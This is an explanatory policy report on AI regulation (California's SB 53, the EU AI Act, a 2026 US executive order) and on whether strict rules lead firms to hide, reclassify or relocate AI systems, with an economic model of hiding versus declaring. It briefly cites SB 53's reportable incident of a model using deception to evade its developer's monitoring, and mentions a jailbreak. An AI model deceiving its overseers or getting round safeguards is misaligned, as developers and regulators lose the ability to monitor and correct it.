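# When strict AI rules push deployment out of regulators' sight

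## What AI rules require firms to show, and how regulators learn the rest

The rules governing how companies and public bodies build, sell and use AI have grown quickly since the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. As of December 2026, they also include American state laws, a presidential order on the most capable models and a days-old European ban on "nudification" apps. Most of these rules depend on information that firms hold and regulators lack. An official who wants to know whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, or whether a new model can break into a bank's network, usually has to get the answer from the company that made it.

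Because of that dependence, a demanding rule could leave the government knowing less about what firms are doing. If the rule burdens any firm that admits to having a certain kind of system, some firms may hide the system, decide that the rule doesn't cover it, or use it only in-house. How often this happens, and whether the lost information ever matters more than the harm the rule prevents, depends a good deal on what the rule requires firms to reveal.

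### Oversight, strictness and deployment

Oversight is a regulator's ability to learn what AI systems exist, what they can do and how people use them, and to act on that knowledge. A capability is something a system can do, whether or not its maker advertises it or has tested for it. Deployment means putting a system into use, whether by selling it, offering it online or using it oneself. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI model without releasing it to customers, for example to help its engineers write code.

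People who call a rule "strict" can mean three different things, that it demands a lot, that it carries a large penalty, or that officials often check whether anyone obeys it. A town, for example, can get tougher on drivers by lowering its speed limit, doubling its speeding fine or installing cameras. "Strictness" is best used only for how much a rule demands or forbids. The frequency and quality of checks determine the detection probability, the chance that the regulator finds a hidden system or breach within a given period.

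Demands, penalties and checks affect a firm differently. Heavier demands increase the burden of having a system known to the regulator, which includes compliance work, delay, restrictions and the chance of refusal. Larger penalties and better checks make hiding a system riskier. A legislature that raises demands and penalties together therefore gives firms more reason both to hide and to comply, and calling the rules "strict" doesn't show which effect is stronger.

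### Disclosure duties: California's SB 53

A disclosure duty lets a firm build and sell what it likes, provided it tells the authorities, and sometimes the public, certain things. The leading example for advanced AI is California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, calls SB 53's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, a stricter version of the same law. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, SB 1047 would have required a kill switch and given developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days and requires no kill switch.

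California's law covers few firms. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which train models with at least 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million and would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California Assembly committee, the bill's backers dropped both provisions to address opponents' concerns. The state's technology department must recommend changes to the law's scope each year, but only the Legislature can make them.

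A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines that, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a transparency report before making a new frontier model available to third parties. A model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger that report. The text of the act, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, separately requires the developer to send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months or, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out, on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

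Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", of which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, where death or injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

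The definitions are narrow, so the theft of a frontier model's weights is not a reportable incident of the first kind if nobody is hurt. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the public learns of them only through an anonymised annual summary.

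Before publishing, a developer may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The same section, which CounselStack also reproduces, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a firm right at the revenue threshold.

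### Registration and self-classification: the AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is used for. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services, and a system intended for one of them normally counts as high-risk. The provider, the firm that develops the system or markets it under its own name, must then meet requirements such as those on risk management, data quality and documentation.

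Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions, according to the European Commission's official online text, *Article 6*. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A program that files job applications by date would probably qualify for this exemption, but one that scores the applicants almost certainly would not, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

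The provider makes this judgement itself, based on the system's intended purpose "as specified by the provider", according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. A firm's own judgement that its system falls outside a rule is called reclassification. Ordinarily, a firm that reclassifies its system has nothing further to report, and the regulator never learns of the system. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, keeps no register of the tools that employers have judged exempt. The AI Act partly closes this gap by requiring a provider who relies on Article 6(3) to write down its assessment before the system reaches the market, give it to a national authority on request, and enter the system in an EU database.

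The Commission wanted to abolish the register entry for self-exempted systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, but that attempt "did not survive the legislative process", as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It keeps the entry but shortens it, even though the legislators call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the preamble.

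The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the information still required: the provider's name and contact details, those of any representative, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, the Article 6(3) condition on which the provider relies, and whether the system is still on the market. The older wording in Statewatch's *Annex II* also included a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and a list of the countries where the provider had put the system on the market, both of which have been removed. An official in Lisbon can see from the database that a firm claims its tool performs "a narrow procedural task", but has to request the assessment to learn the firm's reasons, and cannot tell from the entry whether anyone sells the tool in Portugal.

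Police and migration systems go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. When a provider exempts its own system, the items that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49* lists as required for the restricted entry do not include even the condition the provider relied on.

Little of this is operating yet. The Omnibus moved the classification rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The registration article formally kept its August 2026 date, but it will have little effect until providers have to classify their systems. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026 but published a draft on 19 May, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

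The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Article 73 gives them at most 15 days, or ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Reports normally go to national authorities. Under the Omnibus, they go to the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, if the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it (with some exceptions), or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to a firm that has exempted its system under Article 6(3). For exempted systems, the short register entry is most of what a regulator receives without asking.

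### Approval before release: the June 2026 order and the bills in Congress

Under an approval rule, a firm may not release a system until the government has examined it and agreed. No American law imposes this on AI models in general. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, provides for a similar but voluntary process. It directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", who are early users chosen jointly by the developers and the government.

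Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, though ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Under the order, early access would come in the 30 days before a model is released to partners, so a developer that keeps a model for its own staff never reaches that period.

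Congress is considering a firmer measure, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill also includes incident reporting, an emergency power for the government and a limited override of state law. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called it "a visibility bill at heart".

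Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival bills have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compared the three as they stood on 4 December. None is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, the only one of these measures that clearly covers models before anyone plans to release them.

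### Outright bans: Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits a short list of practices. Since 2 December 2026 the list has included AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to generate such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it by using a system to make the material.

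The legislators wrote in the preamble that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images. A firm may therefore legally hold a model that could produce the forbidden material, and its duties begin when it puts the model on the market or into service.

Of the four types of rule, a ban is the strictest and gives regulators the least information from the firms it binds. Breaches of the bans in Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 5 doesn't require firms to register or file anything, and a firm that reported its own banned system would be admitting a breach.

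### The four channels

A regulator can learn of a system from the firm, from a third party, by inspection or measurement, or from an insider. The rules above rely on some of these more than others.

| Type of rule | Example | Main channel | Other channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | SB 53 | Developer's own reports | Insiders; incident reports from the public |
| Registration and self-classification | AI Act, Articles 6(3) and 49(2) | Provider's own register entry | Authority's request for the written assessment; complaints |
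| Approval before release | June 2026 order (voluntary); MONITOR Act (bill) | Government tests of models that developers submit | Under the order, none that is compulsory |
| Ban | AI Act, Article 5 | Complaints; inspection | Insiders |

A firm's own report takes little effort to obtain and can be detailed, because the firm knows its system better than anyone. But the firm chooses the wording and often decides whether it has to report at all. An approval rule strengthens self-reporting for commercial products, since a company that wants to sell has to go to the regulator first.

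A third-party report is information about a firm that reaches the regulator from someone else, such as a customer, supplier, employer or bank. In California, members of the public as well as developers can report critical safety incidents (California Legislature, 2025). The AI Act lets anyone complain to the authorities, and Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to report serious incidents. These reports all depend on someone noticing that something has gone wrong. Tax offices routinely receive wage data from employers, but none of these rules creates a similar flow of data on AI systems that work as intended.

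Regulators can inspect and measure without relying on a firm's candour, but they need to know where to look. The European Union's Omnibus gave the AI Office powers over the systems it supervises. Officials can enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order a firm to provide access to its AI systems. A firm can decline a "simple request" for information, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the request is made by formal decision, the firm must reply and can face daily penalties if it refuses.

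National authorities are further behind. By late July 2026, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points, and three more countries were awaiting final domestic decisions. SB 53 has no inspection scheme of its own now that the audits have been removed. In Washington, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill promoted by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own.

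Insiders matter most where the other channels are weakest, especially for internal deployment, which no customer sees. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic dangers. That protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who learns the same facts has to rely on California's ordinary whistleblower law.

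## The argument that strict rules reduce oversight, premise by premise

Since at least 2023, critics of strict AI rules have warned that firms and researchers would respond by moving their work out of regulators' sight. Many were arguing against a moratorium, a temporary ban on training more powerful models. The same warning now comes up in debates about licensing and about laws, such as the AI Act, that impose heavier duties on riskier systems.

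### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave one of the fullest versions of this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose expected any realistic pause to cover only some countries. Illegal labs inside those countries would train models on hardware abroad, and would presumably care much less about safety than legal labs do. The least cautious researchers would join foreign labs, some of them working remotely from home. Legal labs would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model.

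A writer for the libertarian magazine Reason (2023) worried more about foreign competition. The writer thought that China's government and developers were unlikely to join a moratorium, and that powerful AI was more likely to be safe if American and European laboratories built it.

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) discussed licensing by comparing AI labs with banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives its supervisors leverage over it. But an AI lab that found supervision intolerable could "relocate, distribute, or open-source". Koonin would prefer labs to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and give a government body confidential access to them, rather than wait for approval before release.

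*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) extends the argument to laws that impose heavier duties on systems assessed as riskier. Such laws give firms reason to reduce their formal exposure instead of their actual impact, shift work across organisational or national borders, and replace regulated practices with less visible ones.

People who want the strictest rules reject the argument most bluntly. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on building AI far more capable than humans. A forum post, *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, raised the fear that an underground lab would win the race while the ban held everyone else back. A commenter who defended the plan replied that secret projects are more likely now, when almost no controls exist, and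 that a good moratorium would deprive them of resources, but granted that a secret project might be more likely to win under a bad moratorium.

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold take the intermediate view that evasion happens but is relatively rare. They model regulation as a game in which companies comply, evade or withdraw.

None of these writers sets out every step. Put together, the argument needs four premises:

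1. A strict rule raises the cost of being seen, meaning everything a firm bears because the regulator knows of its system.
2. Hiding is feasible, and it costs the firm less than being seen.
3. The hidden activity would otherwise have taken place in view.
4. The loss of sight does more harm than the restriction prevents.

Someone who accepts premises 1 to 3 has to agree that the rule reduces the regulator's oversight somewhat, but can still think the rule is worth having.

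### Six ways out of view

People who say that rules drive AI "underground" can mean several different things, and a regulator loses much more information in some of these cases than in others.

| What the firm does | Is the system still in use? | What the home regulator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Conceals: withholds or falsifies information that a rule requires | Yes | Information the firm legally owed it |
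| Reclassifies: judges that its system falls outside the rule | Yes | The reports that would have followed |
| Moves the activity abroad | Yes, elsewhere | Access to premises, staff and records |
| Withholds the product from a market | Not in that market | Little, because there is little local use to oversee |
| Keeps the system in-house | Yes, by the firm's own staff | Customers' complaints, and any duty that release would trigger |
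| Abandons the system | No | Only what it would have learned from watching the system work |

Of the six, only concealment is a breach by definition. Koonin's open-sourcing doesn't fit the table well. Anyone can examine a model whose weights are public, but a regulator can't recall the copies, so it loses the power to act on what it learns.

A company that moves abroad can still sell to customers at home. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then showed snippets to readers in Europe. An AI company could similarly train a model abroad and sell it at home. The home regulator could still test the product but would have trouble finding out how the company made it.

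In December 2016, Uber responded to California's testing rules first by reclassifying its self-driving cars and then by moving them out of the state. On 14 December it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the state's testing permit. The permit cost $150 and required holders to report crashes and, once a year, how often a human driver had to take over. Uber argued that the law covered only cars able to drive without a person monitoring them, and that its own cars still needed one. The Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed, and on 21 December it revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day Uber sent the cars by truck to Arizona, whose governor publicly welcomed them and whose rules required no such reports.

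Uber's move to Arizona left the public with less information about its testing, because Arizona didn't collect the figures that California did. Uber itself hid very little. It had announced the San Francisco service, and the cars' move was public knowledge. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators later listed the state's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. California's paperwork alone probably wouldn't have saved her, since both states relied on the person behind the wheel, who in Tempe wasn't watching the road.

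The case is also awkward for critics of strict rules, because California's rule was light. Twenty other companies already held the permit, and Uber got one itself in March 2017. The difference between the two states' rules probably mattered more than how strict California's was.

When companies have held AI products back from the European Union, the disputes have mainly been about laws other than the AI Act, although people often cite these cases against it. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU until July 2023, while Irish officials examined its handling of personal data. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its new image-handling models in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

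European regulators lost little visibility, because the products were on open sale elsewhere and few Europeans were using them. Europe did lose the use of the products, which is a real drawback of strict rules but separate from any loss of visibility. Meta's models are a partial exception, because Meta published their weights and a European who ignored the licence could run a copy without the company or any regulator knowing.

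### The cost of being seen

Approval rules clearly make it costly to be known to the regulator, mostly through delay. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), said that developers of frontier models earn back a large part of the training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week spent waiting for the government, he said, uses up part of that time.

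Government action outside written rules may also discourage companies from disclosing what their models can do. The Center for American Progress described the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's two models, Fable and Mythos, as an emerging system of de facto licensing. Anthropic had heavily publicised how good Mythos was at finding security flaws, and *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post, suggested that the company was in effect punished for that candour. The post is weak evidence about the government's motives, because it was labelled "low-confidence" and gave the immediate trigger as a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. But a rival that believed its explanation would have a reason to say less about its own models.

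One objection to this premise is that a firm can also gain from being known to the regulator. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against a related claim, that countries must drop safety rules to win the AI race, but part of his case applies here. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that investment flows towards regulated markets, and that companies report faster development under well-designed governance. A firm that sells diagnostic software to hospitals may also want an official approval to show to buyers. Such benefits offset some of the burden of being known to the regulator, and under a light disclosure duty the two could roughly balance.

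Some strict rules require disclosure rather than restraint, and these can help a regulator see more. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points to limits in the Act's reporting duty that could let serious incidents go unreported, such as one involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In that case, the regulator may miss incidents because the rule requires too little disclosure.

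Comparing firms that told the regulator a lot with similar firms that told it little would show whether the premise holds for a given rule. It holds if the more candid firms waited longer and faced more restrictions without winning more customers.

### Hiding an AI system

Koonin thinks AI development is nearly undetectable. Anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, and training a model with 70 billion weights on rented cloud computers looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which need enrichment plants and special materials that inspectors can find.

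But a model of that size is far smaller than today's frontier models, and the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips. A commenter on the forum post *Against an AI Research Moratorium* pointed out that building a large computing cluster in secret is fairly hard, because governments can track what leaves the chip factories and where it goes. Belrose would answer that an illegal lab can use chips in another country, and that enforcement gets harder every year as hardware becomes cheaper and smaller.

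The disagreement depends on how much computing power dangerous AI requires. In the exchange over the Yudkowsky and Soares plan, the critic expected superintelligence to be relatively easy to build, perhaps by a small group using published models as components, while the defender expected it to take enormous resources. Chip controls would expose most serious attempts if the defender is right, but if the critic is right, a ban would stop the conspicuous companies and leave development to people whom nobody is monitoring.

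Chips don't help regulators find more ordinary systems. A program that ranks job applicants can run on any office server, and the applicants may never learn that it exists. Such a program is technically easy to hide, but the people who bought, installed and use it would all have to keep quiet.

Lancieri and colleagues offer a more general reason for doubt, which is that governments can change the law in response. When Microsoft won a court ruling that it need not give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which obliges American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. Firms know governments can do this, which Lancieri and colleagues think partly explains why so few relocate when a new rule arrives. But they define evasion as moving abroad, which is easy to observe, so we can infer little from its rarity about how often firms conceal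 things at home.

Reclassification is cheaper than any of this, because the firm only has to interpret the rule in its own favour. Many proposals cover a model once its training passes a set number of computing operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that such a threshold leaves open, including whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training data with another model, and whether to count the repeated part of a training run twice if the run fails and restarts from a saved point. A firm close to the threshold has an incentive to choose the answers that keep its model below it. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* raised the same doubt about whether anyone could write a size limit without loopholes.

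A model can also fall below a regulatory threshold without its developer trying to evade the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside California's vetoed SB 1047. They would apply the rules to companies, for instance those that spend above a certain amount on AI research and development, so that coverage doesn't depend on the size of any single model.

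Whether a firm is better off hiding an AI system than declaring it also depends on the penalty for hiding and the chance of being caught. Random inspections would provide the most useful evidence, because officials could use them to estimate how many undeclared systems exist among firms that nobody suspected. Tips and complaints lead officials only to the firms that hid their systems badly.

### What would have been visible anyway

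AI companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves however strict the law is, so a rule can be blamed for secrecy that would have existed without it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* explains that selling the best model lets everyone build competing products on it, whereas a lab that keeps it has a good chance of building the best products itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the first company to reach transformative capabilities in-house gains a research advantage that compounds.

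Firms also abandon AI projects for many reasons, which makes it hard to tell what effect a rule has had. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews academic papers, journalism and industry reports, then examines cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. It sorts the causes of abandonment into six groups: legal and regulatory concerns, ethical concerns, feedback from those affected, technical problems during development, lack of resources, and internal politics and priorities. If a system disappears from the market after a new law takes effect, an official might suspect that the firm has hidden it when the firm actually ran out of money or could not get the data.

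The premise also assumes that the regulator would have seen the activity under a looser rule, but a loose rule may not require companies to report anything. In 2016, Arizona required little of Uber and so learned little. Koonin's proposal avoids this problem because it drops prerelease approval but keeps a duty to document and disclose. Critics who only want fewer rules can't claim the same gain in oversight.

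Good evidence would compare similar firms before and after a rule took effect, in places with and without the rule. If in-house use grew just as fast where no rule applied, the rule did not cause the growth. Interviews with staff could also help, since engineers often know why their company shelved a release.

### Weighing lost sight against prevented harm

Suppose that under a loose rule firms carry out 100 risky deployments, all visible to the regulator. After the government adopts a strict rule, firms abandon 50, continue 30 openly, and hide 20. Oversight has suffered, since the regulator used to see every deployment and now misses 20 of the 50 still running. Whether people are worse off depends on how much more harm a deployment does when it is hidden.

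Suppose each visible deployment does one unit of harm on average, and each hidden one does *k* units. The loose rule then leads to 100 units of harm, and the strict rule leads to 30 + 20*k*.

| Harm from a hidden deployment (*k*) | Total under the loose rule | Total under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 70 |
| 3.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 130 |
| 10 | 100 | 230 |

The strict rule does better as long as a hidden deployment is less than three and a half times as harmful as a visible one. More generally, if firms abandon *a* deployments and hide *h*, and a hidden deployment is *k* times as harmful as a visible one, the strict rule does better when *k* is below 1 + *a*/*h*. This threshold doesn't depend on the total number of deployments, so a regulator mainly needs to know how many deployments firms abandon for each one they hide.

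The answer also depends on premise 3. If ten of the 20 hidden deployments would have been hidden under the loose rule too, the strict rule is responsible for only the other ten, and the break-even point rises from 3.5 to 6.

The result also depends on which firms hide. The example treats all deployments as equally dangerous before any are hidden, but cautious firms are more likely to give up and reckless ones are more likely to carry on in secret, much as Belrose predicts for a pause. Suppose that, if regulators could see them, each of the 50 abandoned deployments would do half a unit of harm and each of the 20 hidden ones would do two units. The loose rule then leads to 95 units of harm. The strict rule leads to 30 units from the visible deployments plus 40 multiplied by whatever factor hiding adds, so it leads to more harm than the loose rule once that factor exceeds about 1.6. That threshold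 is much lower than before, although the number of deployments in each group is the same.

The abandoned deployments may also have had benefits. Chappidi and Singh point out that abandonment is good when it stops a system that doesn't work but bad when it stops a well-designed one. If each of the 50 abandoned deployments would have brought 0.4 units of benefit, society loses out on 20 units, and the break-even point in the original example falls from 3.5 to 2.5.

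For some systems, *k* could be below one, because secrecy can limit harm as well as add to it. A hidden system can do more damage because nobody outside the firm can order a fix, and because other firms don't learn from its failures. Its owner may also avoid outside testers who could reveal it. But a firm that wants to keep a system secret can't advertise it or sell it widely, which limits how many people it can hurt. Secrecy also slows development. One reply to *Against an AI Research Moratorium* describes a case in which three leading labs stop work and a fourth continues in secret towards AI that can match human abilities. That AI still arrives later than it would have, by the three labs' lead plus the time the fourth loses by working in secret.

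*k* probably varies widely between kinds of AI. A biased hiring tool that a firm hides does roughly the same harm to each applicant as a visible one, but for longer. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, early warning might allow a quick repair that prevents a disaster, so *k* could be very large.

Regulators also learn what to regulate from the deployments they can see, and even a correct figure for *k* would not capture this. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this learning is perhaps the main task of frontier AI rules for now, because nobody yet knows which properties of a model are dangerous or how to measure them. If a strict rule hides 20 deployments this year, officials could write a worse rule next year, and the table does not include that harm.

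## When hiding costs less than being seen: a model with numbers

The ratio of firms that hide an AI system to firms that abandon it depends largely on the cost of hiding. Economists have modelled such choices since the 1960s, mostly for criminals and tax evaders, and the same reasoning applies to a firm that must declare an AI system to a regulator.

### The firm's choice

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery.

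Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this approach to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to report, knowing the tax rate, the chance of an audit and the penalty. Reporting everything makes the tax bill certain, while under-reporting saves money unless the tax office notices. *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo's later review of the field, describes the decision as a choice under uncertainty by someone who dislikes risk.

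A firm with an AI system can declare it and bear the cost of being seen, hide it, or abandon it. Hiding has a cost too. The firm loses some business by keeping the system quiet. It spends money on hiding effort, and it risks a penalty. The firm hides when

*lost business value + hiding effort + (detection probability × penalty) < cost of being seen*,

as long as the total on the left is also smaller than the benefit the system brings. If hiding and being seen both cost more than the benefit, the firm abandons the system.

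Suppose a system is worth 20 to the firm that owns it (all amounts are in millions of dollars). Being seen costs the firm 11. Hiding costs 2 in lost business and 1 in effort, and carries a 10 percent chance of a penalty of 50. That penalty includes everything that follows detection, such as fines, a forced shutdown and lost customers. The expected penalty is 5, which brings the expected cost of hiding to 8. The firm therefore hides the system, which leaves it 3 better off on average than declaring it.

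Hiding would be less attractive to a firm that dislikes risk. If the firm's directors would rather lose 9 for certain than face a 10 percent chance of losing 50, hiding effectively costs them 12, so they declare.

If the 10 percent chance of being caught recurs every year, a firm that hides for five years has a 41 percent chance of being caught, and its expected penalty rises to about 20. A one-time approval cost of 11 would then be much cheaper than hiding. Firms therefore have most to gain from hiding systems that earn their money quickly, as frontier models do.

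Bans fit the same formula. A firm that declares a forbidden system has to stop using it, so being seen costs at least the system's whole value. The owner of a system worth 20 would accept any hiding cost below 20.

### Doubling the penalty

A government might deter firms from hiding at lower cost by raising fines and inspecting less, because inspectors cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) illustrates this with a fine of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of detection, which gives an expected fine of $1,000. If the state raises the fine to $10,000 and lets the chance fall to 10 percent, the expected fine stays the same and enforcement costs less.

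That reasoning assumes that only the state controls the detection probability. If the penalty for hiding an AI system doubles to 100 and nothing else changes, hiding costs 2 + 1 + 10 = 13, and the firm declares. But suppose the firm can cut the detection probability to 3 percent by spending another 4 on secrecy, perhaps by moving the system to its own servers and letting fewer employees know about it. Hiding then costs 2 + 5 + 3 = 10, so the firm still hides, and the regulator can expect to find three such firms in a hundred instead of ten. The expected penalty has fallen from 5 to 3, even though the penalty has doubled.

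The firm could have bought the same secrecy under the old penalty, but hiding would have cost 2 + 5 + 1.5 = 8.5 with the extra effort, compared with 8 without it. The extra effort saves money only when the penalty exceeds about 57.

A penalty above about 133 would still make declaring the better choice, even for the well-hidden firm. The AI Act's maximum fine for banned practices, 7 percent of worldwide turnover, exceeds that level for companies with turnover above about $1.9 billion. But a small firm may not have the money, and Polinsky and Shavell suggest an offender's wealth as the practical limit on a fine. A penalty of 133 deters a start-up with assets of 60 no more than a penalty of 60 would. The $1 million maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53 adds only 0.1 to the cost of hiding at a 10 percent detection probability.

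### Avoidance: Malik and Sanchirico

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, added offenders' efforts to avoid detection to Becker's theory. In Malik's model, as *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* summarises it, the probability of detection rises with the regulator's monitoring and falls with the offender's spending on avoidance. A larger fine makes that spending more worthwhile. Cutting the chance of detection by one percentage point saves the offender an expected $1,000 if the fine is $100,000, and $2,000 if it is $200,000.

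Malik proved that the highest possible fine is not always best for society, because it leads offenders to spend more on avoidance, which produces nothing useful. In the example, the firm's spending on secrecy rises from 1 to 5.

A larger penalty makes hiding more expensive at any given level of effort, so the lowest possible cost of hiding also rises, from 8 to 10 in the example. Malik's result therefore doesn't mean that bigger fines lead more firms to offend. As long as only effort responds, a larger penalty can't by itself turn an honest firm into one that hides, although it can make the remaining hidden firms harder to find.

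But a government that raises requirements and penalties together can push an honest firm into hiding. Suppose being seen costs the firm 7. With a penalty of 50, hiding costs 8, so the firm declares its system. The legislature then doubles the penalty and adds requirements that raise the cost of being seen to 11. Hiding now costs 10, so the firm hides its system, and the regulator has only a 3 percent chance of finding it.

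Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, asked whether governments can solve the problem by punishing the cover-up as well. The article argues mainly in prose, with the formal model in a separate appendix. Its central claim is that punishing any activity encourages those who still engage in it to conceal it better. This applies to concealment too, so a penalty for destroying records gives people a reason to destroy the evidence that they did so. For example, when a court ordered Morgan Stanley to produce emails in a fraud case, the bank stonewalled. The court then ordered it to produce documents about the stonewalling, and it withheld some of those as well.

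To discourage all concealment, the law would have to punish each further act of concealment more severely than the one before. American practice did the opposite. Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, a person with no criminal record could expect about 18 months in prison for obstructing justice, and about six more months for obstructing the obstruction case. Sanchirico doesn't propose abolishing such penalties, and accepts that they help deter the original offence by making a cover-up riskier. SB 53's penalty for materially false statements about catastrophic risk is one example.

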